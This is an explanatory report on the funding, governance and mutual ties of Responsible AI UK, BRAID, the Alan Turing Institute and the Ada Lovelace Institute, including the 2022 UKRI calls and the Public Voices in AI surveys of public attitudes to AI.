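# Responsible AI UK and its relations with BRAID, the Alan Turing Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute

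## The four organisations and who funds them

Responsible AI UK (RAi UK) is a publicly funded national research programme that the University of Southampton has led since 2023. Its members study how people should build and govern AI systems, and give grants to others who do the same. Three other British bodies have similar aims. BRAID (Bridging Responsible AI Divides) is a University of Edinburgh programme that brings the arts and humanities into research on responsible AI. The Alan Turing Institute (the Turing) is the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute (Ada) is an independent research institute that the Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust, set up in 2018.

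"Responsible AI" here means research and practice intended to make AI systems beneficial, fair, accountable and safe for the people they affect. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that distributes most government research money, defines it more narrowly in *Bridging responsible AI divides (BRAID)* as the practice of developing and using AI in ways that address ethical concerns and minimise the risk of negative consequences. That definition is slightly at odds with one of BRAID's four aims, a public conversation about what good AI could look like, "not just harm reduction".

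UKRI consists of seven research councils, Research England, and Innovate UK, the agency for business innovation. Its core budget comes from the government's science department, according to UKRI's *2024-25 Annual Report and Accounts*. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC) are the most relevant councils here. A council usually publishes a call, an open competition with a fixed budget and purpose, and universities apply. UKRI normally pays 80% of the winning project's full economic cost, and the university pays the rest. Councils also support standing institutes, which UKRI sorts into three kinds: those it owns outright, those that are legally independent (even where UKRI is the main core funder), and those hosted by another organisation, usually a university.

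UKRI's leadership has changed its priorities since UKRI made the awards described below. In *One year of leading UKRI*, its chief executive, Ian Chapman (2026), wrote that UKRI had changed its systems so that all future spending visibly advances knowledge, improves lives or drives growth. The strategy behind this change runs from 2026 to 2031. The current grants to RAi UK, BRAID and the Turing all end in that period, so anyone seeking to renew them will have to argue that their work does at least one of these things.

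### Responsible AI UK

UKRI announced RAi UK during London Tech Week in June 2023, as part of the package set out in *£54m to develop secure AI that can help solve major challenges*. RAi UK received £31 million, more than half of the total, from UKRI's Technology Missions Fund to create a UK and international "ecosystem" for responsible and trustworthy AI. This meant running large research programmes, bringing academics and businesses together on joint work, training industry and the public, and publishing white papers. UKRI also expected the consortium to provide evidence to policymakers and help connect a fragmented field.

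Responsible AI UK's *Vision to Reality*, the annual report for 2023–24, reports that UKRI's investment had grown to £35 million from the £31 million awarded in June 2023. King's College London's *Responsible AI UK* gives the original figure, but the larger one is the better guide to what the programme has had to spend.

RAi UK is a consortium of eight universities working under a grant: Southampton, Nottingham, Cambridge, Glasgow, Swansea, King's College London, University College London (UCL) and Queen's University Belfast. Together they cover all four nations of the UK. Its leaders have company-style titles. Gopal Ramchurn, a professor of AI at Southampton, is chief executive, Gina Neff of Cambridge is deputy chief executive, and Matt Jones of Swansea is chief operating officer. Ramchurn has led RAi UK from the start, and Responsible AI UK's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) still lists him as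 chief executive. Bashar Nuseibeh of the Open University, which is not one of the eight, took over as chair of the research side in July 2025. The operations staff are based at Southampton, Nottingham and King's.

Unlike the holders of an ordinary research grant, RAi UK's members are both researchers and funders. They bid successfully for UKRI's money, then began running their own funding competitions. The first call for proposals opened in July 2023, two months after the programme started. By the time of the first annual report, RAi UK had launched 23 research projects and funded six more on skills, and outside academics had supplied hundreds of peer reviews. The money committed to projects was over £17 million according to the report's introduction, or over £15 million according to Ramchurn's foreword. Both figures are close to half the total budget.

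The consortium's own people were also doing research. Fifteen early-career researchers had joined and were developing work for a "Coordinating Keystone", a project that Joel Fischer of Nottingham was to lead. At the time, Fischer also chaired the research pillar, one of the programme's five working divisions. He could therefore help steer a portfolio of other people's projects while running one himself. This makes RAi UK harder to classify than a research council, whose staff do not compete in the field they fund. RAi UK can collaborate with the other three bodies on one project and fund them on the next.

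RAi UK's own figures suggest that it depends heavily on UKRI funding. Its 2025 report estimates at least £3 million in follow-on funding from other grants and activities. A results table in the same report, which RAi UK drew from the research-reporting system Researchfish in August 2025, lists £1.9 million under "future funding". Even the higher figure is less than a tenth of what UKRI put in.

RAi UK's own timeline has the programme starting on 1 May 2023, a month before the June announcement. An August 2026 blog post on its website puts the start in 2022, which is probably a slip or a reference to the bidding, since the call was already open in December of that year. The end date comes from the original call. The University of Cambridge's *Responsible and trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2022), a summary for would-be applicants, gives the length of the grant as five years, ending on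 31 March 2028. King's also describes a five-year programme, though the period from 1 May 2023 to that date is four years and eleven months. UKRI planned the March 2028 date before it had chosen a winner, so the final grant may differ. The programme was still active in November 2026, with an all-hands meeting scheduled for January 2027.

### BRAID

BRAID is some months older than RAi UK and less than half its size. Like RAi UK, it is a grant-funded programme based at a university. AHRC funds it, and its directors are two University of Edinburgh professors, Ewa Luger of the Institute for Design Informatics and Shannon Vallor, a philosopher who holds a chair in the ethics of data and AI. The Institute for Design Informatics' *BRAID* gives the programme's budget as £15.9 million over six years. The programme was originally called "Enabling a responsible ecosystem".

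BRAID's directors think the first wave of work on responsible AI left gaps between academics and industry, and between both groups and the people who write policy and regulation. They want to learn from that work, make the arts and humanities more central, and spread the resulting knowledge more widely. BRAID pursues these aims mostly by funding other people's projects. Its fellows, for example, are academics who work directly with an organisation outside the university. UKRI counts 25 fellowships so far, with partners that include Microsoft and the schools inspectorate Ofsted. BRAID has also commissioned artists, and seven of their works were shown in Edinburgh in August 2025.

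Luger and Vallor lead BRAID in partnership with the Ada Lovelace Institute and the BBC's research and development arm, according to both UKRI and the Institute for Design Informatics.

The two main sources give different end dates for BRAID. The Institute for Design Informatics says it runs from 2022 to 2028. UKRI calls it a six-year programme but gives its dates as October 2022 to May 2029, which is six years and seven months. May 2029 is the safer date to use because UKRI updated its account on 26 October 2026. The project dates do not show which is right, because even the longest grants should finish around the start of 2028, which fits either end date. These grants began in January 2025 and fund three-year "demonstrators" that try out responsible AI in a particular setting.

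### The Alan Turing Institute

The Turing, by contrast, is a registered charity and a company limited by guarantee, so it has members instead of shareholders. The Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) dates the institute's founding to March 2015 and lists its members as EPSRC, UCL and the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford and Warwick. Each founding member has a right to one seat on the board, and independent trustees must at least match them in number. The Turing fits the legally independent type in UKRI's scheme of institutes, although EPSRC is both a member and its largest funder.

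Among the Turing's members, Edinburgh is the home of BRAID, and Cambridge and UCL belong to RAi UK. *Vision to Reality* also lists Jack Stilgoe of UCL, deputy chair of RAi UK's pillar for coordinating the field, as a fellow of the Turing.

The Alan Turing Institute was set up for data science and added AI to its remit only in 2017, according to its *Annual Report 2023–24* (2024). The charity's legal object is still education and research "in the fields of data sciences", with no mention of AI. Ethics nevertheless became one of the institute's strengths. Its researchers worked with two government bodies to write guidance on AI ethics for the public sector, which the institute describes as the first of its kind in the world. UKRI's *The Alan Turing Institute* (2023) also gives the institute the role of bringing together the UK's AI and data science community, in partnership with EPSRC. UKRI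 last updated that description in June 2023, the same month it gave RAi UK a similar task.

In May 2024 EPSRC awarded the Turing £100 million in core funding for April 2024 to March 2029, rising by £1 million a year from £18 million to £22 million. This is the institute's most secure funding, but much of its income comes from elsewhere. Of the £49.0 million it received in 2024–25, research councils supplied £22.7 million, a little under half, and a defence and security partnership brought in £14.4 million through a subsidiary company. The Charity Commission's *Financial history THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE* lists expenditure of £58.13 million for that year against income of £48.97 million, the second year running in which the institute spent more than it received.

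Responsible AI is a small part of these accounts, as far as it can be identified. In March 2025 the Turing held £0.6 million in reserve for its safe and ethical AI programme, down from £0.8 million a year earlier. This is a reserve rather than a budget, and the programme may well have had other income. The Turing is also a funder. About a quarter of its total spending went on grants to partner institutions, and in a single year these grants came to nearly as much as RAi UK had committed to projects by its first annual report.

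Jean Innes, named as chief executive in both of the Alan Turing Institute's annual reports, resigned in August 2025. George Williamson held the post by September 2026, according to the institute's recruitment notice, *Appointment of Non-Executive Director and Member of the Board of Trustees (x2)*. The notice also gives the institute's current purpose as trusted, reliable AI that strengthens national resilience in defence, national security, climate and critical infrastructure. This follows a change of direction that UKRI has pressed for. In April 2026 a review panel concluded that the institute's value for money was not yet satisfactory, according to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that reviewers saw "positive progress" by the end of November.

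### The Ada Lovelace Institute

Ada is the only one of the four that does not depend on a UKRI grant. The Nuffield Foundation, which funds research on education, welfare and justice, established it in early 2018. The Foundation's *Carly Kind appointed Director of the Ada Lovelace Institute* puts the initial funding at £5 million over five years. Eight partners helped to establish Ada, including the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Wellcome Trust and the Turing, so Ada's link with the Turing is older than either RAi UK or BRAID.

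The Ada Lovelace Institute's independence means independence from government and industry. It remains closely tied to the Foundation, which is its main funder and appoints the members of its Oversight Board. The institute's *Our funders* also acknowledges money from other sources. The Foundation appointed Shannon Vallor, co-director of BRAID, in which Ada is a partner, to the board, as the Edinburgh Futures Institute announced in *Centre for Technomoral Futures Director is new Ada Lovelace Institute Oversight Board*.

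Carly Kind was the first director of the Ada Lovelace Institute. Gaia Marcus became director six years after it was founded. The Nuffield Foundation's *Gaia Marcus appointed as new Director of the Ada Lovelace Institute* highlights her experience inside and outside government.

Ada's purpose is still close to its original one, to ensure that data and AI work for people and society and that the benefits are fairly shared. The Nuffield Foundation's *Ada Lovelace Institute (Ada)* sets out more pointed objectives for 2025–28. Staff are to study how AI affects people, especially in public services, assess what would give companies and others a reason to manage AI's risks, and look at ways of redistributing power and opportunity. A national institute with a defence mission would be unlikely to adopt that last objective, and a body funded by research council grants might hesitate to.

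### Size and timing

RAi UK's budget averages roughly £7 million a year over its planned life, and BRAID's roughly £2.7 million. The Turing's core grant averages £20 million a year, and Ada began on £1 million a year. The UKRI grants to RAi UK, BRAID and the Turing end between March 2028 and May 2029 if the latest dates hold, while Ada has no end date.

| Body | Form | Main funder | Money | Dates | Main activity |
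|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAi UK | Consortium of eight universities under Southampton | UKRI (Technology Missions Fund) | £31m award, later £35m | May 2023 to March 2028 (date in the call) | Research on responsible AI and grants to others |
| BRAID | Programme at the University of Edinburgh | AHRC | £15.9m over six years | October 2022 to 2028 (Edinburgh) or May 2029 (UKRI) | Arts and humanities research, fellowships and demonstrators |
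| The Turing | Charity and company limited by guarantee | EPSRC | £100m core grant over five years; £49.0m total income in 2024–25 | Since March 2015; core grant to March 2029 | Data science and AI research, now centred on resilience, security and defence |
| Ada | Independent research institute under the Nuffield Foundation | Nuffield Foundation | £5m for the first five years | Since early 2018, no end date | Research and policy work on AI's effects on people and society |

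## What the funding calls required and where the money went

BRAID and RAi UK both grew out of open calls in 2022. AHRC published its call in the spring and required applicants to have Ada's support. EPSRC, AHRC, Innovate UK and the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC) published a joint call towards the end of the year. Applicants to that call could not have Ada's support.

### AHRC's 2022 call

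AHRC wanted one person, or two sharing the job, to direct "Enabling a Responsible AI Ecosystem", a three-year programme that later became BRAID. According to UKRI's *Becoming the programme director for Enabling a Responsible AI Ecosystem*, the director would keep an academic post and give at least 60% of full-time hours to the programme. Every application had to include Ada, which AHRC had already chosen as "collaborating partner".

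Applicants first had to send AHRC an expression of interest by 15 June 2022. AHRC ran a quick eligibility check and passed the form to Ada. Ada's staff then met the applicant, if they had time, and decided whether to write a letter of support. Anyone they turned down could not apply, according to AHRC's *How to engage with the Ada Lovelace Institute regarding proposals* (2022). AHRC expected Ada to support several candidates, leaving a panel to make the final choice.

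Ada also had a representative on that panel, alongside researchers from several disciplines and people from industry, government and the third sector. The panel's criteria included how fully a proposal used the opportunities that Ada offered. Applicants also had to explain how their plans aligned with or complemented Ada's 2021–24 strategy.

After the appointment, Ada would help the director choose the programme's themes and define the scope of later funding rounds. They would also jointly design and deliver core activities, such as public events, evidence reviews and responses to government consultations. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Programme Director for Enabling a responsible AI ecosystem* (2022) describes this as "a strategic decision-making role". AHRC remained responsible for administering the larger funding competitions.

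AHRC's stated reasons were Ada's "unique, independent position in the UK landscape" and the fit between Ada's strategy and the programme's aims. Ada had also advised AHRC since 2019 on how to support research on AI ethics, and the two organisations had jointly funded the JUST-AI network, a pilot research project that ran from 2020 to 2022 and included visiting fellowships.

In a background note for applicants, the Ada Lovelace Institute (2022) listed three more projects that AHRC had supported: one on the ethics of recommendation systems with the BBC, one on AI and genomics with the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, and one on research ethics with Exeter University and the Turing. Ada had therefore already worked on AHRC-funded projects with the Turing and with the BBC, which later became BRAID's other partner.

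The call did not require bids to include the Turing. When an applicant asked whether to include it, AHRC confirmed this and added that proposals should not focus on a single UKRI institute or investment, because the programme needed to keep diversifying the voices involved. The reply is in a question-and-answer document with the same title as the call, AHRC's *Becoming the programme director for Enabling a Responsible AI Ecosystem* (2022). Every bid did have to include Ada as a partner. That requirement is consistent with AHRC's reply because Ada is not a UKRI institute, but it makes the argument for diversity a little odd.

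AHRC gave the post to Vallor and Luger, as the Centre for Technomoral Futures, which Vallor directs, announced.

### The money reserved for Ada

AHRC reserved at least £288,000 a year of the director's grant for Ada, or £864,000 over three years, which is 24.7% of the £3.5 million available.

The call gave a figure of £3.5 million and said AHRC would fund 80%, but did not make clear whether the figure was the full economic cost or only AHRC's share. In its answers to applicants, AHRC said that it would pay no more than £3.5 million and that the full cost could be higher. About 30% of AHRC's payment was to be for "exceptions", costs that AHRC covers in full because the money leaves the host university. Ada's funding was in this category, so Ada did not have to contribute the 20% that a university normally does.

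If exceptions came to exactly 30%, they would total £1.05 million, and Ada's minimum would take up more than four-fifths of that. The other £2.45 million would cover 80% of costs of about £3.06 million, leaving the university to pay roughly £610,000. The programme's full cost would then be about £4.1 million. Ada's share of that would be 21%, slightly below the "about a quarter" it would receive of AHRC's money.

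It is less clear whether the reservation outlasted the first three years. AHRC had set that term to match the government's spending review and told applicants that more money might follow. In slides for a December 2022 briefing, EPSRC (2022) put the AHRC programme at £8.5 million, which presumably included the fellowships and demonstrators AHRC was funding separately. The total later reached £15.9 million, of which Ada's original £864,000 would be only about 5%.

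UKRI's *BRAID Scoping to Embed Responsible AI in Context*, a 2023 call, still describes Ada as the collaborating partner. In October 2026 UKRI still listed Ada as a partner but gave no sum. At £288,000 a year until May 2029, the later of BRAID's two end dates, Ada would receive about £1.9 million. This is only a projection, and AHRC may have changed the rate or stopped reserving money.

### The call that created RAi UK

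The four funders of RAi UK also wanted a single leadership team, but with a much larger budget. Under the full text of the call, UKRI would pay up to £25 million, which is 80% of a full cost of £31.25 million. This explains why the University of Cambridge's summary gives a total budget of £31.2 million. UKRI could add £5 million if it approved the winner's plan for the later years.

The funders required the winning team to work "in close collaboration" with the Turing and Ada while developing the programme and bringing researchers together. Neither institute could write a letter of support for any bidder, and applicants did not need to have worked with either. The programme's governance would also be separate from both. The duty to collaborate was very loose, because the funders reserved no money for the two institutes and specified no joint projects.

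EPSRC took a similar approach to the Turing's role in AI research hubs it was funding at the same time. It expected every hub to have or develop links with the Turing, but would not make these compulsory. The Turing would not write letters of support for hub applicants either, and reviewers would ignore any earlier contact between applicants and the Turing.

The terms for RAi UK did not require applicants to have previously engaged with the Turing or Ada, but the assessment criteria gave "a history of engagement with existing relevant national institutes" as one way to show that a consortium had suitable members. A team that had worked with the Turing could therefore have gained some credit, even though it could not submit a letter to prove this.

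The call opened by promising "working closely with other actors and investments". Applicants had to include people from AI programmes that UKRI already funded in their leadership team, show support from across that group, and present a credible plan for keeping those programmes involved. UKRI warned that bids without existing links to several of them were unlikely to be competitive. In practice, applicants needed ties with other UKRI grant-holders before they applied, whereas ties with the Turing and Ada could wait until after the award.

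The Turing may have had slightly more influence on the call's design. In its equality assessment of the call, EPSRC (2022) named the Turing but not Ada among the groups with which UKRI had discussed its AI strategy, although Ada could fall under "contacts at universities and institutes". Being consulted on a strategy is also a much weaker role than the one AHRC gave Ada.

| Term | AHRC's call for a programme director (BRAID) | Joint call for a leadership team (RAi UK) |
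|---|---|---|
| Ada's place in a bid | Compulsory partner | Not required |
| The Turing's place in a bid | Not required | Not required |
| Letters of support | Compulsory from Ada | Unavailable from Ada or the Turing |
| Assessment | Ada representative on the panel | No seat specified for either institute |
| After the award | Ada helps set themes and funding rounds | Close work with both institutes, separate governance |
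| Reserved money | At least £288,000 a year for Ada | None for either institute |
| UKRI's payment | Up to £3.5 million over three years | Up to £25 million over about five years, with a possible £5 million more |

RAi UK's grant could still reach the two institutes indirectly. The funders suggested dividing it into three roughly equal parts: one for the leadership team and its research, one for further research by the consortium, and one for competitions open to others. Ada, the Turing and the Digital Good Network later shared £750,000 through RAi UK for work on public voices in AI, according to the University of Southampton's *£12million for UK projects to address challenge of rapid AI advances* (2024). This money came from an extra UKRI investment, not from any entitlement in the original call.

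### BRAID's fellowships

Most of BRAID's grants to other researchers came from money that AHRC held separately from the directors' £3.5 million. In 2022 AHRC planned to fund about 20 fellowships and five demonstrators. It later also funded ten scoping projects, at a total cost of £2.2 million, which ran for six months in 2024 and examined what responsible AI would mean in settings such as policing and education. Applicants for the scoping projects had to cover at least three disciplines but did not have to involve the Ada Lovelace Institute.

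The first 17 fellowships cost £2.4 million, or about £141,000 each. The University of Edinburgh's *Research initiative to build collaborative and creative AI futures* lists them all with their partners. Applicants could take up a problem set by an organisation such as the BBC or Microsoft Research, or propose a partner of their own, according to the university's *Academics and industry unite for responsible AI*. Microsoft Research had three fellows and the BBC had two. Twelve other organisations, including Ada and the Turing, had one each.

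Ada's fellow was Federica Lucivero, an associate professor at the Ethox Centre, a bioethics centre at Oxford. Her work focused on how policymakers can prepare for the effects of AI systems that do not yet exist or have barely reached the market. She argued that foresight involves considering what a technology might do to society and whether that would be acceptable, as well as making predictions. When it announced the award, the Ethox Centre said she planned to design tools for this with Ada, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, humanities scholars and artists, and to pilot them. The tools were meant to strengthen policymakers' "moral imagination".

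This is a good example of what AHRC wanted from the fellowships. Lucivero brought expertise in ethics, and Ada had contacts among the people who might use the tools. But the collaboration was narrower than the list of partners suggests. The Nuffield Foundation describes Ada and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics as semi-autonomous bodies that are legally part of the Foundation. The two bodies had already worked together on AI and genomics with AHRC's support.

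The Turing's fellow was Anna-Maria Sichani of the University of London, whose project was on responsible AI training for people who work in cultural heritage. Most of the Turing's members are universities, so the partnership took Sichani less far outside academia than a fellowship with a publisher or a gallery would have.

The University of Edinburgh calls Ada and the Turing "project partners", but this does not necessarily mean that they hosted the fellows or received any of the £2.4 million. All the fellows came from universities, five of them from Edinburgh.

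BRAID later joined the British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences, in funding seven more fellowships. These place researchers in government departments to work on the ethics and regulation of AI and other digital technologies, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Edinburgh academics help expand responsible AI fellowship programme in UK Government*. Through them, BRAID funds researchers who work closer to policymakers, without going through Ada. With the original 17, there are 24 fellowships, though UKRI currently counts 25.

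### Benefits and risks of a compulsory partner

AHRC had sensible reasons for requiring Ada as a partner. Academics who win large grants often have to build links with regulators and campaigners from scratch, and Ada already had them. AHRC hoped that the director would bring academic authority and that Ada would bring connections to different communities. Naming the same partner for all applicants also prevented any university from signing Ada up exclusively.

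The Ada Lovelace Institute gained a steady income and a say in how the Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC) spent money on Ada's own field, without having to write the winning bid. In its note to applicants, Ada acknowledged the influence it already had, listing "shaping the AHRC's approach to fostering the field of AI ethics" among the benefits of its relationship with the council.

The obvious risk is a conflict of interest. Ada advised AHRC on how to fund AI ethics, and AHRC then created a programme in which Ada had guaranteed funding. Ada also helped decide who could apply to run that programme and who won. AHRC's eligibility check and mixed panel limited this power, but could not help applicants who failed to get a letter. A researcher with serious objections to Ada's approach had good reason not to apply.

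At AHRC's information sessions, someone asked whether Ada would support a proposal that took a different strategic approach from its own. AHRC replied that Ada would, and that the director did not have to "fall in line with the Institute's strategy". But it added that Ada was looking for "a degree of alignment" so that the joint work would be consistent with its other work. This is only partly reassuring, because Ada would judge how much alignment was enough and the call required applicants to address the matter in writing.

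The funding also raises a question about the Ada Lovelace Institute's independence, which Ada says covers academic institutions as well as government and industry. AHRC's money comes from the government, and under the 2022 call it reached Ada through a university's grant. There is a personal connection as well, because Vallor was appointed to Ada's Oversight Board.

A plausible danger is that Ada's staff would hesitate to criticise how UKRI funds responsible AI, because they helped to design part of that funding and received some of it. These ties do not give ministers control over Ada's findings. AHRC is not Ada's main funder, and Ada publicly acknowledges the money.

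AHRC guarded against one conflict of interest by barring the directors' team from applying for the fellowships and demonstrators, since the team would help shape those competitions. Ada would help shape them too, but its note to applicants said that it might host a fellow or contribute to a demonstrator. Ada became a partner in one of the first 17 fellowships, Lucivero's. Microsoft Research was a partner in three, so there is little sign that Ada used its position to gain more.

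## Public Voices in AI, a project shared by RAi UK, the Turing and Ada

Public Voices in AI ran from April 2024 to March 2025 and aimed to bring the public's views into AI research, development and policy. It was a satellite project, meaning that it came under RAi UK but used extra money from UKRI. Helen Kennedy, a professor of digital society at the University of Sheffield, led the project. She directs the ESRC's Digital Good Network, which studies how to define and build good digital societies, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *The Digital Good Network*. The other partners were Ada, the Turing, UCL and Elgon Social Research, a private company. BRAID also contributed money.

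### The working group and the budget

The project probably grew out of RAi UK's working group on public participation, chaired by Jack Stilgoe of UCL, a member of RAi UK's leadership. The other members were Kennedy, Mhairi Aitken of the Turing, Octavia Reeve of Ada, Diane Beddoes of the public dialogue programme Sciencewise, and Jeni Tennison, founder of Connected by Data, an organisation that helps communities influence how others use data. RAi UK asked the group to decide which questions about AI most needed public discussion, commission small pieces of research, and set the agenda for a larger initiative.

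Stilgoe, Kennedy and Aitken all joined the Public Voices in AI team. So did Octavia Field Reid of Ada, who appears to be the same person as Reeve, and the project hired Connected by Data to run its advisory panel. Five of the six people advising RAi UK on public participation therefore worked on the project or belonged to an organisation that did. This made it easy to form a partnership quickly. It also meant that the advisers did much of the work that followed, just as Ada had advised AHRC before receiving its money.

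UKRI's *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances* puts the project's budget at £750,000, while the University of Sheffield's *Public Voices in AI* puts it at £850,000. Both date from around May 2024, so a later top-up is unlikely to explain the difference. UKRI usually pays 80% of a project's full economic cost, but that does not explain it either, because the full cost would then be £937,500.

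The extra £100,000 may have come from BRAID. The credits of the University of Sheffield's film, also called *Public Voices in AI*, list both RAi UK and BRAID as funders, and O'Keeffe (2025) adds in *Making good* that BRAID supported Ada's research with local communities. UKRI funds BRAID, so Sheffield could reasonably have described the whole sum as UKRI's investment. But this explanation is a guess, because nobody has published how much BRAID contributed.

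### Who did what

| Strand | Who did it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence review | Sheffield | Review of 320 pieces of evidence on public attitudes |
| Survey of the public | Ada and the Turing | 3,513 UK residents |
| Survey of AI researchers | Probably UCL | 4,260 researchers in several countries |
| Community research | Ada | 47 people in three places |
| Practical resources | Elgon, with the Digital Good Network | Framework and self-assessment workbook |
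| Synthesis | Digital Good Network and Elgon | Film, events and summaries |
| People's Advisory Panel | Connected by Data | Six members, six meetings |

UCL is the likeliest home for the survey of AI researchers because each of the other partners has a different strand to its name.

Reema Patel of Elgon wrote the framework, which sets out ways to involve people at different stages of AI development. It runs from "low power" to "high power" and draws on Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, according to RAi UK's *Public Voices in AI*. On such scales, people at the low end only receive information or give opinions, and people at the high end help make decisions. The team also produced introductory slides and a collection of examples from other projects.

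The People's Advisory Panel consisted of six members of the public who had already taken part in public engagement on AI. They met between July 2024 and February 2025, according to Connected by Data's *Public Voices in AI*. They discussed which uses of AI the survey should cover, which communities the proposed research would miss, and how to present the evidence review. In November 2024 they also met officials from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and commented on early plans for the government's digital centre. Their experience probably improved the advice, but it also made the panel less typical of the public.

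Public Voices in AI reserved up to £195,000, about a quarter of its budget, for participatory research with groups that are harmed by AI or tend to be overlooked by researchers. Responsible AI UK says four projects received money, including ones involving the Workers' Observatory and the Migrants' Rights Network. Applications were open from 31 May to 20 June 2024, which is not long for a small community group to write a bid, especially one that has never applied for research money.

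### The evidence review

Susan Oman and Sara Cannizzaro of Sheffield reviewed research on how people feel about AI and looked at who produced that research. For each item, they recorded the researchers' motives, funding and methods, who answered the questions, and which kinds of AI the respondents discussed.

The reviewers' main result was that researchers who are positive about AI tend to find that the public is positive too, while critics tend to find concern. Oman concludes in *Improving AI is reliant on evidence that includes people’s experiences and opinions* that researchers' motives and methods affect what they find. This is plausible, since a team chooses which technologies to ask about and how to word the questions. But Oman gives no figures for the strength of the pattern. If the reviewers judged a team's attitude from the same publication as its findings, some of the pattern would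 result from that method.

Oman also criticises "inclusion washing", in which researchers target a particular group to give the impression that it accepts AI. In one example, researchers reported that Black women supported AI in breast cancer diagnosis after asking only Black women, with questions that made this answer likely. In other cases, researchers collected demographic data but did not analyse how opinions differed between groups. *Re-viewing evidence as call to action*, a set of slides by Oman and Cannizzaro, adds that researchers reported concern as their headline finding less often than the two had expected.

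### The Ada and Turing surveys

Ada and the Turing had surveyed the public once before the project began. Their report, *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), is based on answers from 4,010 adults in Great Britain in November and December 2022. A grant from the Turing and AHRC probably paid for the survey, judging by an acknowledgement in slides by Modhvadia and Sippy.

The 2022 survey covered 17 uses of AI, from phone unlocking to autonomous weapons. Each person answered questions about nine of them, which kept the survey to about 20 minutes. Most people thought that 11 of the 17 uses were beneficial, and nine in ten thought this about detecting cancer risk. More than half were concerned about six of the uses, most often driverless cars (72%) and autonomous weapons (71%). Only 90 respondents were Black and 261 were Asian, too few to compare ethnic groups reliably.

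Public Voices in AI paid for a second wave, which the National Centre for Social Research (NatCen) carried out in October and November 2024. NatCen invited 5,650 people from its standing panel, whose members it had recruited at random, and 3,513 took part. This time the two institutes included extra people from groups that surveys often miss. The final sample had 1,319 people on low incomes, 962 with low digital skills, 433 Asian people and 198 Black people, with some people in more than one group. The results were weighted to match the UK population.

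The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) describes how difficult it was to recruit enough Black participants. The researchers wanted at least 380 people from each ethnic group and compared nine survey companies before choosing NatCen. But NatCen's panel had only 353 Black members, and although it invited all of them, the researchers got little more than half the number they wanted.

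The 2024 survey asked every respondent about eight uses of AI. Six came from the earlier survey, and the new ones were general-purpose large language models (such as ChatGPT) and mental health chatbots. People could say that a technology was both beneficial and concerning, and the results for six of the uses show that many did.

| Use of AI | Beneficial | Concerning |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition in policing | 91% | 39% |
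| Large language models | 63% | 47% |
| Robotic care assistants | 55% | 58% |
| Assessing eligibility for welfare benefits | 47% | 59% |
| Driverless cars | 45% | 75% |
| Mental health chatbots | 36% | 63% |

Awareness was lowest for some of the uses that could affect people most. Only 18% had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for benefits, compared with 93% for driverless cars. Four in ten had used a large language model. Some 72% said laws would make them more comfortable with AI, and 88% thought it important that government or regulators could stop the use of a harmful product. Half felt decisions about AI did not represent their views, while 27% felt they did.

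The extra respondents helped reveal some differences between groups. Facial recognition in policing concerned 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people, compared with 39% of the public. But 80% of each group thought large language models were beneficial, compared with 63% nationally. People on low incomes saw less benefit relative to their concerns for most technologies, even after the researchers controlled for age, education and other factors. Black respondents tended to report more concern than benefit, but this was not statistically significant after the same adjustment.

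The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort with AI* (2025) simplifies these results by describing underrepresented groups as more concerned about AI and less likely to see its benefits. This is true of facial recognition and of many results for people on low incomes. But Black and Asian people were more positive than average about several technologies, and people on low incomes were less concerned than average about large language models. Oman's review should make readers wary of such summaries, particularly as Ada campaigns for stronger regulation.

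The two institutes also drew different lessons. Field Reid, speaking for Ada, criticised the government's "current inaction" on AI legislation, while Helen Margetts of the Turing stressed the importance of the government's promise to fund regulators. Public money evidently did not stop Ada from criticising ministers, though criticising UKRI's own funding decisions would be a harder test of its independence.

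#### What changed between the two surveys

Concern rose for all six AI uses that appeared in both surveys, while views of their benefits stayed roughly the same. The largest published increase in concern about a use was for welfare assessment, from 44% to 59%. The share of people worried that facial recognition in policing would gather and share their personal information rose from 38% to 56%. The share who said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable rose from 62% to 72%.

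The institutes questioned different people each time, so these changes cannot show that any individual changed their mind. The 2022 survey also used a different panel, run by the research company Kantar, and left out Northern Ireland. Weighting corrects for the extra respondents in 2024, but not for every difference between the panels. The institutes treat the comparisons as signs of a trend, not as conclusive evidence.

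The questionnaire also differed in smaller ways. In 2022 the introduction defined AI as technology for tasks "commonly thought to require intelligence". The 2024 version referred to human reasoning and logic, and mentioned that AI can generate text, images, music and videos. People also judged each technology alongside a different set of others. These changes alone probably don't explain a rise of 15 percentage points, but they could easily account for a rise of two or three.

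ChatGPT may have caused the increase. OpenAI released it two weeks after the 2022 fieldwork began, so the first survey mostly captured opinion from before the publicity around generative AI. But two surveys are not enough to separate ChatGPT's effect from the effects of other events in those two years.

### "Making good"

Ada's community research first asked people what they wanted for society, and then asked about AI. Eleanor O'Keeffe and colleagues worked with 47 people in Belfast, Brixton and Southampton in 2024. In each place, two community researchers helped design the work and recruit people, many of whom had experienced exclusion. About 26% of participants said they had a disability, and 19% had faced exclusion because of their citizenship.

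The researchers used workshops with arts activities, interviews, observation and notes to see how people formed their views over time, which a questionnaire cannot show. Fieldwork began a few weeks after the riots that followed the Southport murders, when relations between communities were tense in many parts of the country.

Participants took public good to mean fairness, social connection and services that let people live meaningful lives. They thought AI had to fit in with that, and did not see AI for public good as a programme or a set of tools. They accepted that AI mattered to the economy but doubted that starting with a technical solution would fix social problems. They also wanted communities to have more control over how AI enters their lives.

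Ada's staff turned these views into four expectations and developed them with participants at a final workshop in March 2025:

- AI should be equitable and support people's abilities.
- It should care for human and community needs.
- It should serve future generations, including children.
- Organisations should use it with consideration, and only where it is necessary and works.

Few people would disagree with these, so they are of limited use to a minister choosing between two policies. The last is the most demanding because it gives a reason not to use AI at all.

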